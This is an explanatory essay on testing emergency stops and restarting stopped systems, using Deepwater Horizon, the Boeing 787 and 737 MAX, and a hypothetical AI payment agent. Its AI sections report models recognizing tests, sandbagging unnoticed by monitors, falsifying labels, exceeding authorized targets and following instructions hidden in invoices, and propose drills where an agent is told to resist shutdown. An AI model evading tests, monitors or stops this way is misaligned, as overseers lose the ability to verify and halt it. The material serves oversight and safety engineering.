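### The Deepwater Horizon blowout preventer

On April 20, 2010, gas from the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon. A blowout preventer, a stack of devices for sealing the well, stood on the seabed about 5,000 feet below. One of these devices, the blind shear ram, had blades that were supposed to cut the drill pipe and close the well.

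An automatic system called the deadman was supposed to close this ram if the preventer lost electrical power, communications and hydraulic pressure from the rig. It didn't matter what had caused the loss, and nobody had to press anything. But the deadman needed batteries to act. Two control pods, blue and yellow, could each close the ram alone, and the CSB found hidden faults in both:

- In the blue pod, bad wiring apparently gave a false signal that the rig's power and communications had failed. The pod switched to its 27-volt battery and ran it flat before the accident.
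- In the yellow pod, the valve that operated the ram had two electric coils, one as a backup for the other. Someone had wired them so that their magnetic fields canceled out, and with both coils on, the valve stayed shut. A dead 9-volt battery probably left one coil without power, which allowed the other to open the valve.

In the CSB's account, the second fault in the yellow pod canceled the first, and the ram closed. But the drill pipe had buckled and part of it lay outside the blades, so the ram punctured the pipe without sealing the well, and the oil kept flowing.

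Other investigators disagree with parts of this. The engineering firm DNV, in a study published by the US offshore regulator (BOEMRE's *Forensic Examination of Deepwater Horizon Blowout Preventer*, 2011), thought the ram most likely closed on April 22, when a remotely operated vehicle triggered a different mechanism, but could not rule out the deadman. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) also favors April 22, partly because the flow did not drop after the explosion, and describes the battery and wiring faults as disputed. The three investigations also explain the buckling differently. DNV attributes it to the upward force of the flowing well, the Academy's committee to the weight of the pipe above, and the CSB mainly to the difference in pressure between the inside and outside of the pipe. All three agree that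 the trapped pipe kept the ram from sealing.

The disagreement over the yellow pod's valve came partly from a faulty test. DNV reported that the valve worked with both coils on but sometimes failed with only one, and attributed the failures to deposits that had built up in storage. Later work showed that the switches on the test equipment powered both coils when the tester selected one, and only one when the tester selected both. The CSB's account of the valve is more convincing because it explains these later results. The date the ram closed remains uncertain.

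At the time, neither regulations nor industry guidance required testing the deadman. The required weekly tests could close the ram at low pressure, without using the high-pressure circuit that contained the miswired valve.

A simple test of the whole system might not have found the faults either. Each of the two pods had two electronic modules, and the crew would have seen the same successful result whether all four modules worked or only one did. Suppose each module has a 20% chance of being dead, independently of the others. At least one is dead 59% of the time, but the test fails only if all four are dead, which happens once in 625 times. The CSB criticizes the industry standard that followed the accident for allowing this kind of test.

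The manufacturer's factory procedure was much better. It tests each module separately, in two ways:

1. Cut the power and communications, and check for 30 seconds that nothing happens. Then cut the hydraulic pressure, and check that the sequence starts within 15 seconds.
2. Repeat this with the hydraulic pressure cut first.

The 30-second waits test for false stops. The CSB says the blue pod's wiring would have started the sequence during one of them.

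Even this procedure would not have shown that the ram couldn't cut an off-center pipe. Companies rarely test the ram by cutting pipe because doing so can damage the blades. The Academy's committee found that nobody had designed or tested the preventer for the conditions of a real blowout.

### What a run of successes proves

A single successful cut would not have shown that the ram was reliable. If an override fails on each demand with probability p, it passes n independent trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, which is the highest rate at which the override would still pass every trial one time in 20. For large n, the bound is about 3/n.

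| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Showing a failure rate of 0.001 therefore takes about 3,000 trials, or 750 years of quarterly tests. A single failure raises the number to about 4,700. Manufacturers can reach these totals sooner by pooling results from thousands of identical valves, if the valves work in similar conditions.

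The trials must also be independent and resemble real demands. Pressing the same button 3,000 times on the same program in the same state is closer to one trial than to 3,000, because it will never reveal a bug that only a different input would trigger.

An intruder looks for inputs that make the override fail. Suppose a stop fails for one in every 3,000 combinations of inputs. Testers who try 3,000 combinations at random have a 37% chance of finding no failures, and their results would then suggest a failure rate of at most 0.1%. An intruder who finds a failing combination can use it every time, so the failure rate during an attack is 100%.

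Attackers can also keep trying. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model released in September, says the model resisted 99.79% of attempts to redirect it with instructions hidden in outside content. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker with 1,000 attempts would have an 88% chance of getting through at least once. An override should have to meet the standard OpenAI uses in another set of attack tests, where the model is counted as successful only if it withstands all n attempts.

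### AI models that recognize tests

An AI system may behave well in a test because it has recognized the test. If a stop depends on the system's cooperation, a trial may therefore not show whether the stop would work in real use. Models now often say that they suspect they are being tested. Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 said this in about 13% of transcripts from an automated assessment. Anthropic took this as an urgent sign that its test scenarios needed to be more realistic.

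How often GPT-6 Astra shows awareness of being tested depends heavily on the test. When OpenAI replayed about 54,000 of its own past coding tasks with simulated tools, the model's written reasoning showed this awareness in 9.6% of them, against 2.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, used scenarios designed to tempt the model into deception or sabotage, and found test awareness in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior it saw were not substantial evidence either way. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card for OpenAI's next model as reporting more signs of test awareness.

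One of Apollo's results shows that a perfect record with one prompt may not hold with another. Astra falsified no data labels in 20,000 runs in which the prompt explained the harm that false labels would do. By the 3/n rule, its failure rate with that prompt should be below 0.015%. Without the explanation, it falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, a rate more than eleven times that bound.

Testers could discard every trial in which the model mentions being tested. If that removes half of 3,000 successful trials, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles to 0.2%. But the model may have recognized some of the remaining tests without writing it down. OpenAI found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor did, so the lack of any mention is weak evidence that Astra was unaware of the test.

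Test awareness doesn't necessarily explain all of a model's good behavior. When OpenAI compared only the coding tasks in which neither model showed awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags for misbehavior than Sol. The results of a test based on the Hugging Face incident are harder to interpret. Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time and Astra never did, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The system card reports that Astra often reasoned in this test about whether the task was deliberately impossible. The essay *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* says that the result can't rule out that the model is only pretending to be well aligned.

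A model can also mistake reality for a test. The UK AI Security Institute, which also tested Astra, notes that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before attacking targets outside their task. A model could similarly ignore a genuine stop command because it thinks the command is part of a test.

The best solution is to rely on stops whose success doesn't depend on what the model believes. For example, whether a bank rejects a canceled key depends on the bank, so ordinary trials can measure it. Operators can test a cooperative stop by stopping the real agent at random moments during ordinary work, where there is no artificial scenario to recognize. This is practical only if a stop does little harm, and an agent that accepts a hundred unimportant stops might still resist one that interferes with its goals.

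### A test plan for each cause

Since no single test covers all four causes, each needs its own test and its own definition of failure.

| Cause | Test | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Random hardware fault | Cut each supply of power, pressure and data, separately and in different orders. Trigger each stop channel with the others disconnected. | A channel can't bring the system to its safe state alone and in time, or the system restarts when the supply returns. |
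| Design error | Inject frozen, false and impossible sensor readings, and crash the control program. Have someone outside the design team work out the trip limits again. | The override does nothing, acts at the wrong limit or leaves the system in an unsafe state. A success that nobody can explain also counts. |
| Intrusion | Give outsiders an ordinary employee's access, and ask them to disable the stop, trigger it falsely and lock out the staff. | They succeed once at any of the three. |
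| AI system with an unwanted goal | Tell an isolated copy of the agent to keep working by any means it can find, then stop it from outside. | A service accepts any action from the agent after the deadline, or the agent alters any part of the override. |

In the hardware tests, staff should check the final element itself. The Deepwater Horizon preventer could signal that it had received a command, but it had no sensors to show whether a ram had moved. The order in which staff cut the supplies matters because equipment may respond differently depending on which supply fails first, as the valves at Fukushima did. The IEC also requires a check of what happens when the supplies come back.

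The yellow pod shows why the table should include unexplained successes. In DNV's tests after the accident, the pod closed the ram all three times, but the first closure came late. The CSB attributes the delay to the miswired valve, which stayed shut until a battery died during the test. A tester who recorded three passes and ignored the delay would have missed a fault that could disable the pod once it had fresh batteries. Staff at the Saudi plant attacked with Triton learned too late that an unexplained stop deserves the same suspicion.

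If the outsiders fail to defeat the stop, the company learns only that those people could not do it with the time and access they had. It should record how much time and access they were given, since failing after two days is weaker evidence that the stop is secure than failing after two months. If they succeed, the company should repair the weakness and have different people try again, because the first group may keep looking in the same places.

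Ordering the agent to resist avoids much of the problem of the agent recognizing the test, since it doesn't have to believe that the situation is real. OpenAI similarly tests its monitors by telling the model to evade them. But the agent may not try its hardest. When told to underperform on purpose, Astra could do so without OpenAI's monitors noticing. Human attackers should therefore work alongside the agent and try whatever it overlooks. The copy must have no route to real systems, because the attack on Hugging Face also began inside a test.

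Even if all of this works, the people who have to order the stop may fail to do so. Goteti expects trained people to fail 1% to 10% of the time without stress, and far more often under stress. A drill that everyone expects measures the failure rate without stress, so some drills have to be unannounced.

An AI company might run a drill by sending a realistic severe alert at 3 a.m. and timing the response against a deadline like the one in OpenAI's 30-minute rule. The drill fails if nobody answers, if the person who answers can't log in or waits for a manager's approval, or if the deadline passes while the team is still looking for the cause. It also fails if the team stops the wrong system.

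Even a company that ran a drill every month for a year without a failure could conclude only that the override's failure rate was below about 22%. Drills are more useful for finding particular obstacles, such as an expired password or an out-of-date phone number, than for measuring reliability.

If a stop would be dangerous or very expensive, the drill can end just before the final element acts, and staff can test that last step during a planned shutdown. Frequent drills may lead staff to assume that a real alert is another exercise, so they should learn that an alert was a drill only after responding to it.

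## Restarting after a stop whose cause is not established

People can often stop a system without knowing what is wrong with it, because the same stop works for many causes. Restarting it is harder, because unless somebody has learned or changed something in the meantime, the system is as dangerous after ten days as it was when it stopped.

Salem's owners restarted their reactor with both breakers still faulty, and the Saudi plant restarted in June 2017 with the intruders still in its network. Both systems had stopped safely, but restarting them brought back the danger.

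### Before anyone restarts

The operators first have to keep the system in its safe state, which may fail over time, as the brakes did at Lac-Mégantic. They also need clear rules about what may still move. When the FAA, the US aviation regulator, grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, its order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), let planes already in the air fly on to their next planned landing but not take off again. It also allowed permits for non-passenger flights for storage, repairs or testing.

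Repairs and reboots can destroy evidence, so staff should next copy the computer's memory and disk before they switch it off or fix it, and keep the copies where the stopped system can't access them. They should also check how reliable the records are. After a battery fire on a Boeing 787, investigators found that its flight recorder had kept storing old values as if they were new. Sorting these out delayed their understanding of the data, according to the NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014).

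The same activity may also be continuing through another account or on another machine. The search should also cover identical equipment that hasn't failed yet. The 787 that caught fire had a second battery of the same model, as did every other 787.

### The Boeing 787

On January 7, 2013, cleaners found smoke in the cabin of a Japan Airlines 787 parked in Boston with no passengers aboard. The smoke came from a burning battery used to start the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that generates electricity. Nine days later, a main battery failed on an All Nippon Airways flight in Japan, and the plane made an emergency landing. Both airlines stopped flying their 787s, and later that day the FAA grounded those flown by U.S. airlines.

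Boeing had estimated that a battery cell would vent (release gas or smoke) about once in 10 million flight hours. The whole fleet had flown less than 52,000 hours. If the estimate had been right, the chance of two such events by then would have been less than one in 70,000, so the estimate was almost certainly wrong. Boeing had based it on about 14,000 industrial cells of similar design, none of which had failed. Boeing also believed that a short circuit inside one cell would not spread to the others. The main evidence was a single test in 2006, in which the battery's manufacturer drove a nail through a cell and the neighboring cells got hotter but didn't vent.

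The planes returned to service under a directive that took effect on April 26, 100 days after the grounding. The FAA (2013) acknowledged in it that investigators had not yet determined the cause of either failure. Boeing and the FAA had instead considered "all potential causal factors" and agreed on three layers of protection:

1. Make it less likely that a cell fails. Boeing insulated the cells electrically, secured their terminals with locking nuts, improved the drainage and narrowed the range of voltages at which the battery worked.
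2. Keep a failure from spreading. More insulation went between the cells, and vents in the battery case let hot gas escape.
3. Protect the plane if the whole battery burns. A sealed steel enclosure surrounds the battery, and a disc in it bursts under pressure to release heat and smoke through a titanium duct to the outside.

The first layer depends on guesses about the cause, since locking nuts help only if loose terminals are a problem, but the steel enclosure works the same way whatever started the fire. The enclosure was also cheap compared with a grounded airliner, since the whole modification cost about $465,000 per plane.

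The NTSB finished its investigation of the Boston fire in November 2014, nineteen months after the 787 returned to service. It concluded that a short circuit inside one of two cells had started the fire, and it ruled out overcharging and several other explanations. It couldn't determine what caused the short circuit because the heat had destroyed the evidence. The manufacturing process could leave wrinkles and stray particles in the cells, and either can cause a short, but the NTSB couldn't show that they had done so here. The 787 might never have flown again if the FAA had required a root cause before letting it return.

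In January 2014, vapor came out of a battery on a 787 parked in Tokyo. Boeing officials said the redesign appeared to have contained the problem, according to KSL's *NTSB points to battery defect in Boeing 787 fire*. This is only one event, on the ground, as described by the manufacturer, but it suggests that the first layer had not removed every cause and that the other two were worth having.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

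The FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying after its first crash, which killed 189 people in October 2018. The flight recorder showed false readings of the plane's angle to the oncoming air, and stabilizer movements that matched repeated commands from MCAS, the system that could push the nose down. The plane's previous crew had switched off the stabilizer motor and landed safely, and the FAA concluded from this that an average crew could cope, according to its own account (FAA, 2020). On November 7 it ordered airlines to use a revised emergency procedure while Boeing worked on the software. One crew's success was very little evidence that the procedure would be enough.

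The second Boeing 737 MAX crash, on March 10, 2019, killed 157 people. Two days later the FAA's acting head announced that the agency had no basis for grounding the planes, and the day after that he grounded them (The Regulatory Review, *The Grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX*, 2019). New evidence from the wreckage and better satellite tracking had shown similarities between the two flights. In the order, the FAA did not claim to know the cause and cited only the "possibility of a shared cause", which was enough to justify a stop.

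The restart required much more. The FAA lifted the order on November 18, 2020, after 20 months, the longest grounding of a jetliner in US history according to Levin (2020), in *FAA gives Boeing 737 Max the green light to fly again*. By then the FAA had identified how the design failed, and Boeing had corrected it:

- MCAS had relied on one sensor at a time. The new software compares two and disables MCAS for the rest of the flight if they disagree by too much, with 5.5 degrees as the threshold.
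- MCAS could push the nose down again and again while a false reading lasted. It now acts only once each time the measured angle rises too high.
- Repeated commands could move the stabilizer so far that the pilots couldn't hold the nose up with the control column. The software now stops before that point.

More than 40 FAA staff spent over 60,000 hours on the review, which also turned up a fault that had played no part in the crashes. It was an extremely unlikely computer failure that pilots would have had to respond to quickly. Boeing added a monitor that automatically shuts off the false commands such a failure could produce. Airlines had to install the software, test both sensors on every plane and retrain their pilots before carrying passengers.

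The FAA lifted the grounding order while Ethiopia's investigation of the second crash was still open. It could do so because data from both flights already showed what MCAS had done and which false reading had triggered it. Investigators can identify a design fault well enough to correct it while questions about training or maintenance remain unanswered.

### Two routes to a restart

The 737 MAX returned to service mainly because engineers had found and removed the cause, while the 787 returned mainly because they had contained the harm from a battery fire for every cause they could think of. Both cases mixed the two approaches. The limit on how far MCAS can move the stabilizer would help even if something other than the known cause triggered MCAS falsely, and some changes to the 787's battery were meant to remove likely causes.

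| | Remove the identified cause | Contain the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence needed | An explanation that fits all the records, a test in which the fault produces the failure and the fix prevents it, and proof that the fix has reached every copy | A list of plausible causes and of the ways each could do harm, and a test in which someone starts the failure deliberately under the worst conditions |
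| Unavailable when | The failure destroyed the evidence, or several explanations fit equally well | Nobody can limit the harm, or the cause could also disable the barrier |

The NTSB wanted a containment test for aircraft batteries, in which engineers force one cell to overheat and show that nothing dangerous leaves the battery case. It also quoted an industry guideline that recommends the same approach for assumptions that could be disastrous if wrong. Engineers can show that the design limits the consequences of such an error.

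Containment suited the 787 because the plane has four generators on its engines and can keep flying if it loses a battery. A steel box could not have contained a fault in the 737 MAX's flight controls, because the danger was in how the plane moved. Boeing couldn't just remove MCAS either, because the plane needed it or a comparable system to meet the FAA's handling rules.

A rough calculation shows what each route contributes. Let w be the chance that the cause is still present after the repair, r the chance that it then makes the system fail again within a year, and k the chance that containment doesn't hold. The risk of a harmful failure in that year is

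w × r × k.

Suppose r is 0.5, a good diagnosis leaves a 30% chance of having fixed the wrong thing, and containment fails one time in 20.

| Restart with | w | k | Risk in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Diagnosis and repair only | 0.3 | 1 | 15% |
| Containment only | 1 | 0.05 | 2.5% |
| Both | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.75% |

With these invented figures, containment without diagnosis is six times safer than a fairly confident diagnosis without containment. The last row is probably too optimistic, because if the diagnosis was wrong, the real cause is one nobody expected, and the barrier may be weaker against it.

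### Restarting an AI agent

Published guidance on telling apart the possible causes of a stopped AI agent's failure is hard to find, so the following example is based on reasoning and has not been tested. An agent that pays a company's suppliers has sent 30 payments to accounts nobody recognizes. The company has had the bank cancel the agent's key, but nobody knows why the agent sent the payments.

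Staff keep the key canceled and pay urgent bills by hand. They ask the bank to hold any payments it hasn't yet made. They disconnect the agent's server from the network but leave it running until they have copied its memory, then save its disk, the exact version of the model and every document the agent read that day. The bank watches for attempts to use the canceled key, and an attempt from an unfamiliar address would mean somebody else has it.

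| Cause | What would point to it | What restart it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Random hardware fault | Account numbers are wrong by a digit or two, and the same inputs produce correct payments on another machine. | The same software and model on replaced hardware |
| Design error in the payment program | The model asked for the right account, but the program ordered a payment to another one. It does so on every machine, perhaps since a recent update. | An earlier version of the program, once tests show it lacks the error |
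| Intrusion | The bank received orders that the model never requested, or an invoice contained hidden instructions to change the account. | A rebuilt server with new credentials, after staff have closed the way in |
| AI system with an unwanted goal | The model asked for the payments itself, with sound hardware and no planted instructions, and a fresh copy does the same. | A retrained model that passes new tests, or a different model |

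Staff can work backward from the bank, comparing the orders it received with those the program sent, then with the requests the model made, and finally with what the model had read. The first mismatch shows where the fault occurred. If there is no mismatch, they can replay the day's inputs to a fresh copy of the model that has no access to real money.

A replay that goes well proves little. If the model misbehaves in one run out of 50, staff would need about 150 replays to have a 95% chance of seeing it misbehave. The model may also recognize the replay as a test, or staff may have missed whatever triggered the misbehavior. An unwanted goal is therefore the hardest of the four causes to rule out, but failing to find another explanation doesn't prove the model has one.

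Containment allows a restart while the cause is in doubt. The bank could limit the agent to paying suppliers on an approved list, up to $50,000 a day, and require two employees to change the list. The limit would hold whether the cause was a faulty chip, a bug, an intruder with the agent's key or a model with an unwanted goal. The worst loss would be $50,000 a day sent to known suppliers, who could usually return it. This works only if neither the agent nor an intruder can act as either employee. Containment would not work for an agent that administers the company's whole network, because nobody could list everything it might do. That agent should stay off, or a different system should take over its work.

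The company can also bring the agent back in stages, as Anthropic did with the two Claude models withdrawn in June 2026. The agent might at first only propose payments for a person to enter, and later make small payments itself.

### What a clean copy can cure

After a break-in, technicians often wipe a machine and restore it from an earlier copy. This works because the copy doesn't contain whatever the intruder changed, such as a file or a password. Issuing new credentials then makes the stolen ones useless.

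Training gives a model its goals by setting its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. A clean copy has the same weights, so if they lead the model to pursue an unwanted goal, the copy will pursue it too, however carefully the company has stored it. Reinstalling the model would be like replacing the burned 787 battery with a new one of the same design. Restoring an ordinary program from a copy likewise brings back any bug that was in it when the copy was made.

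Reinstalling the model from a saved copy may not remove the fault. If an intruder tampered with the model before the company saved that copy, the copy is corrupted too. An agent that follows instructions hidden in an invoice will follow the next ones after a reinstall, so the company has to fix that weakness or limit what the agent can do. Some agents keep notes between tasks, and a strange goal may come from those notes rather than the weights. Staff can check by running one fresh copy with the notes and another without them. If only the copy with the notes misbehaves, deleting them may be enough, though staff should still find out how they got there.

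Retraining changes the weights, but it may teach the model to hide the behavior that led to the stop instead of giving it up. A retrained model therefore needs containment too, at least until it has a long record of real work.

### The cost of staying stopped

Waiting for certainty about the cause can be expensive. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion in April 2010, the US government suspended most new deepwater drilling for six months, starting May 28. A federal court blocked the order in June, and the Interior Department issued a new one on July 12, to run until November 30.

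The main piece of evidence, the Deepwater Horizon's blowout preventer, was still on the seabed. The Department of the Interior's *Decision memorandum regarding the suspension of certain offshore permitting and drilling activities* (2010) nevertheless made clear that drilling would not have to wait for every investigation to finish. The department wanted better safety measures, a workable way to contain another blowout, and enough ships and equipment to clean up another spill, since the current spill was using most of what existed. The containment and cleanup measures would be useful whatever had caused the accident.

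The suspension ended seven weeks early, on October 12. According to the Department of the Interior's *Termination of the suspension of certain offshore permitting and drilling activities* (2010), new rules dealt with the "suspected root causes", and each company had to show that it could get containment equipment promptly after a blowout. Each company's chief executive also had to certify that the company was following the rules. These conditions combined the two routes. The containment requirement mattered because the forensic report on the blowout preventer did not come out until the following year.

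The U.S. government's *Estimating the Economic Effects of the Deepwater Drilling Moratorium* (2010) estimated that a six-month suspension would reduce drilling operators' spending by $1.8 billion, or about $10 million a day, and eliminate 8,000 to 12,000 jobs, most of which would return. An earlier official estimate of 23,000 jobs assumed that companies would lay off all their rig workers, but most kept them. Even the lower estimate may be too high, because some drilling would have stopped after such an accident anyway. IADC's *Moratorium, Jobs, and Oil Revenue* records that Louisiana officials criticized the method and objected that the government had done the analysis only after the suspension began. The second objection is fair, because an estimate of the cost is most useful before anyone decides how long a stop should last.

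The government kept the cost down by stopping only the activity it was worried about. Wells already producing oil kept producing, and rigs in the middle of drilling could continue to the next point where they could safely close the well.

Containment also shortens the time it is worth staying stopped to wait for a diagnosis. Suppose the payment agent's absence costs $20,000 a day, another failure would cost $10 million, and a diagnosis would, as before, lower w from 1 to 0.3. Without containment, the diagnosis would reduce the expected loss from $5 million to $1.5 million, so waiting would be worthwhile for up to 175 days. With containment, it would reduce the expected loss only from $250,000 to $75,000, so waiting would be worthwhile for less than nine days. After that, the agent can run within its limits while the investigation continues.

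A company that has another way of doing the work is under less pressure to restart too soon. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, advises organizations to plan for an AI shutdown because it could disrupt their daily operations. For the payment agent, the plan might be to keep a current list of suppliers and have two people who know how to pay them. If that lowered the cost of the stop to $5,000 a day, the company could wait four times as long for a diagnosis at the same total cost.
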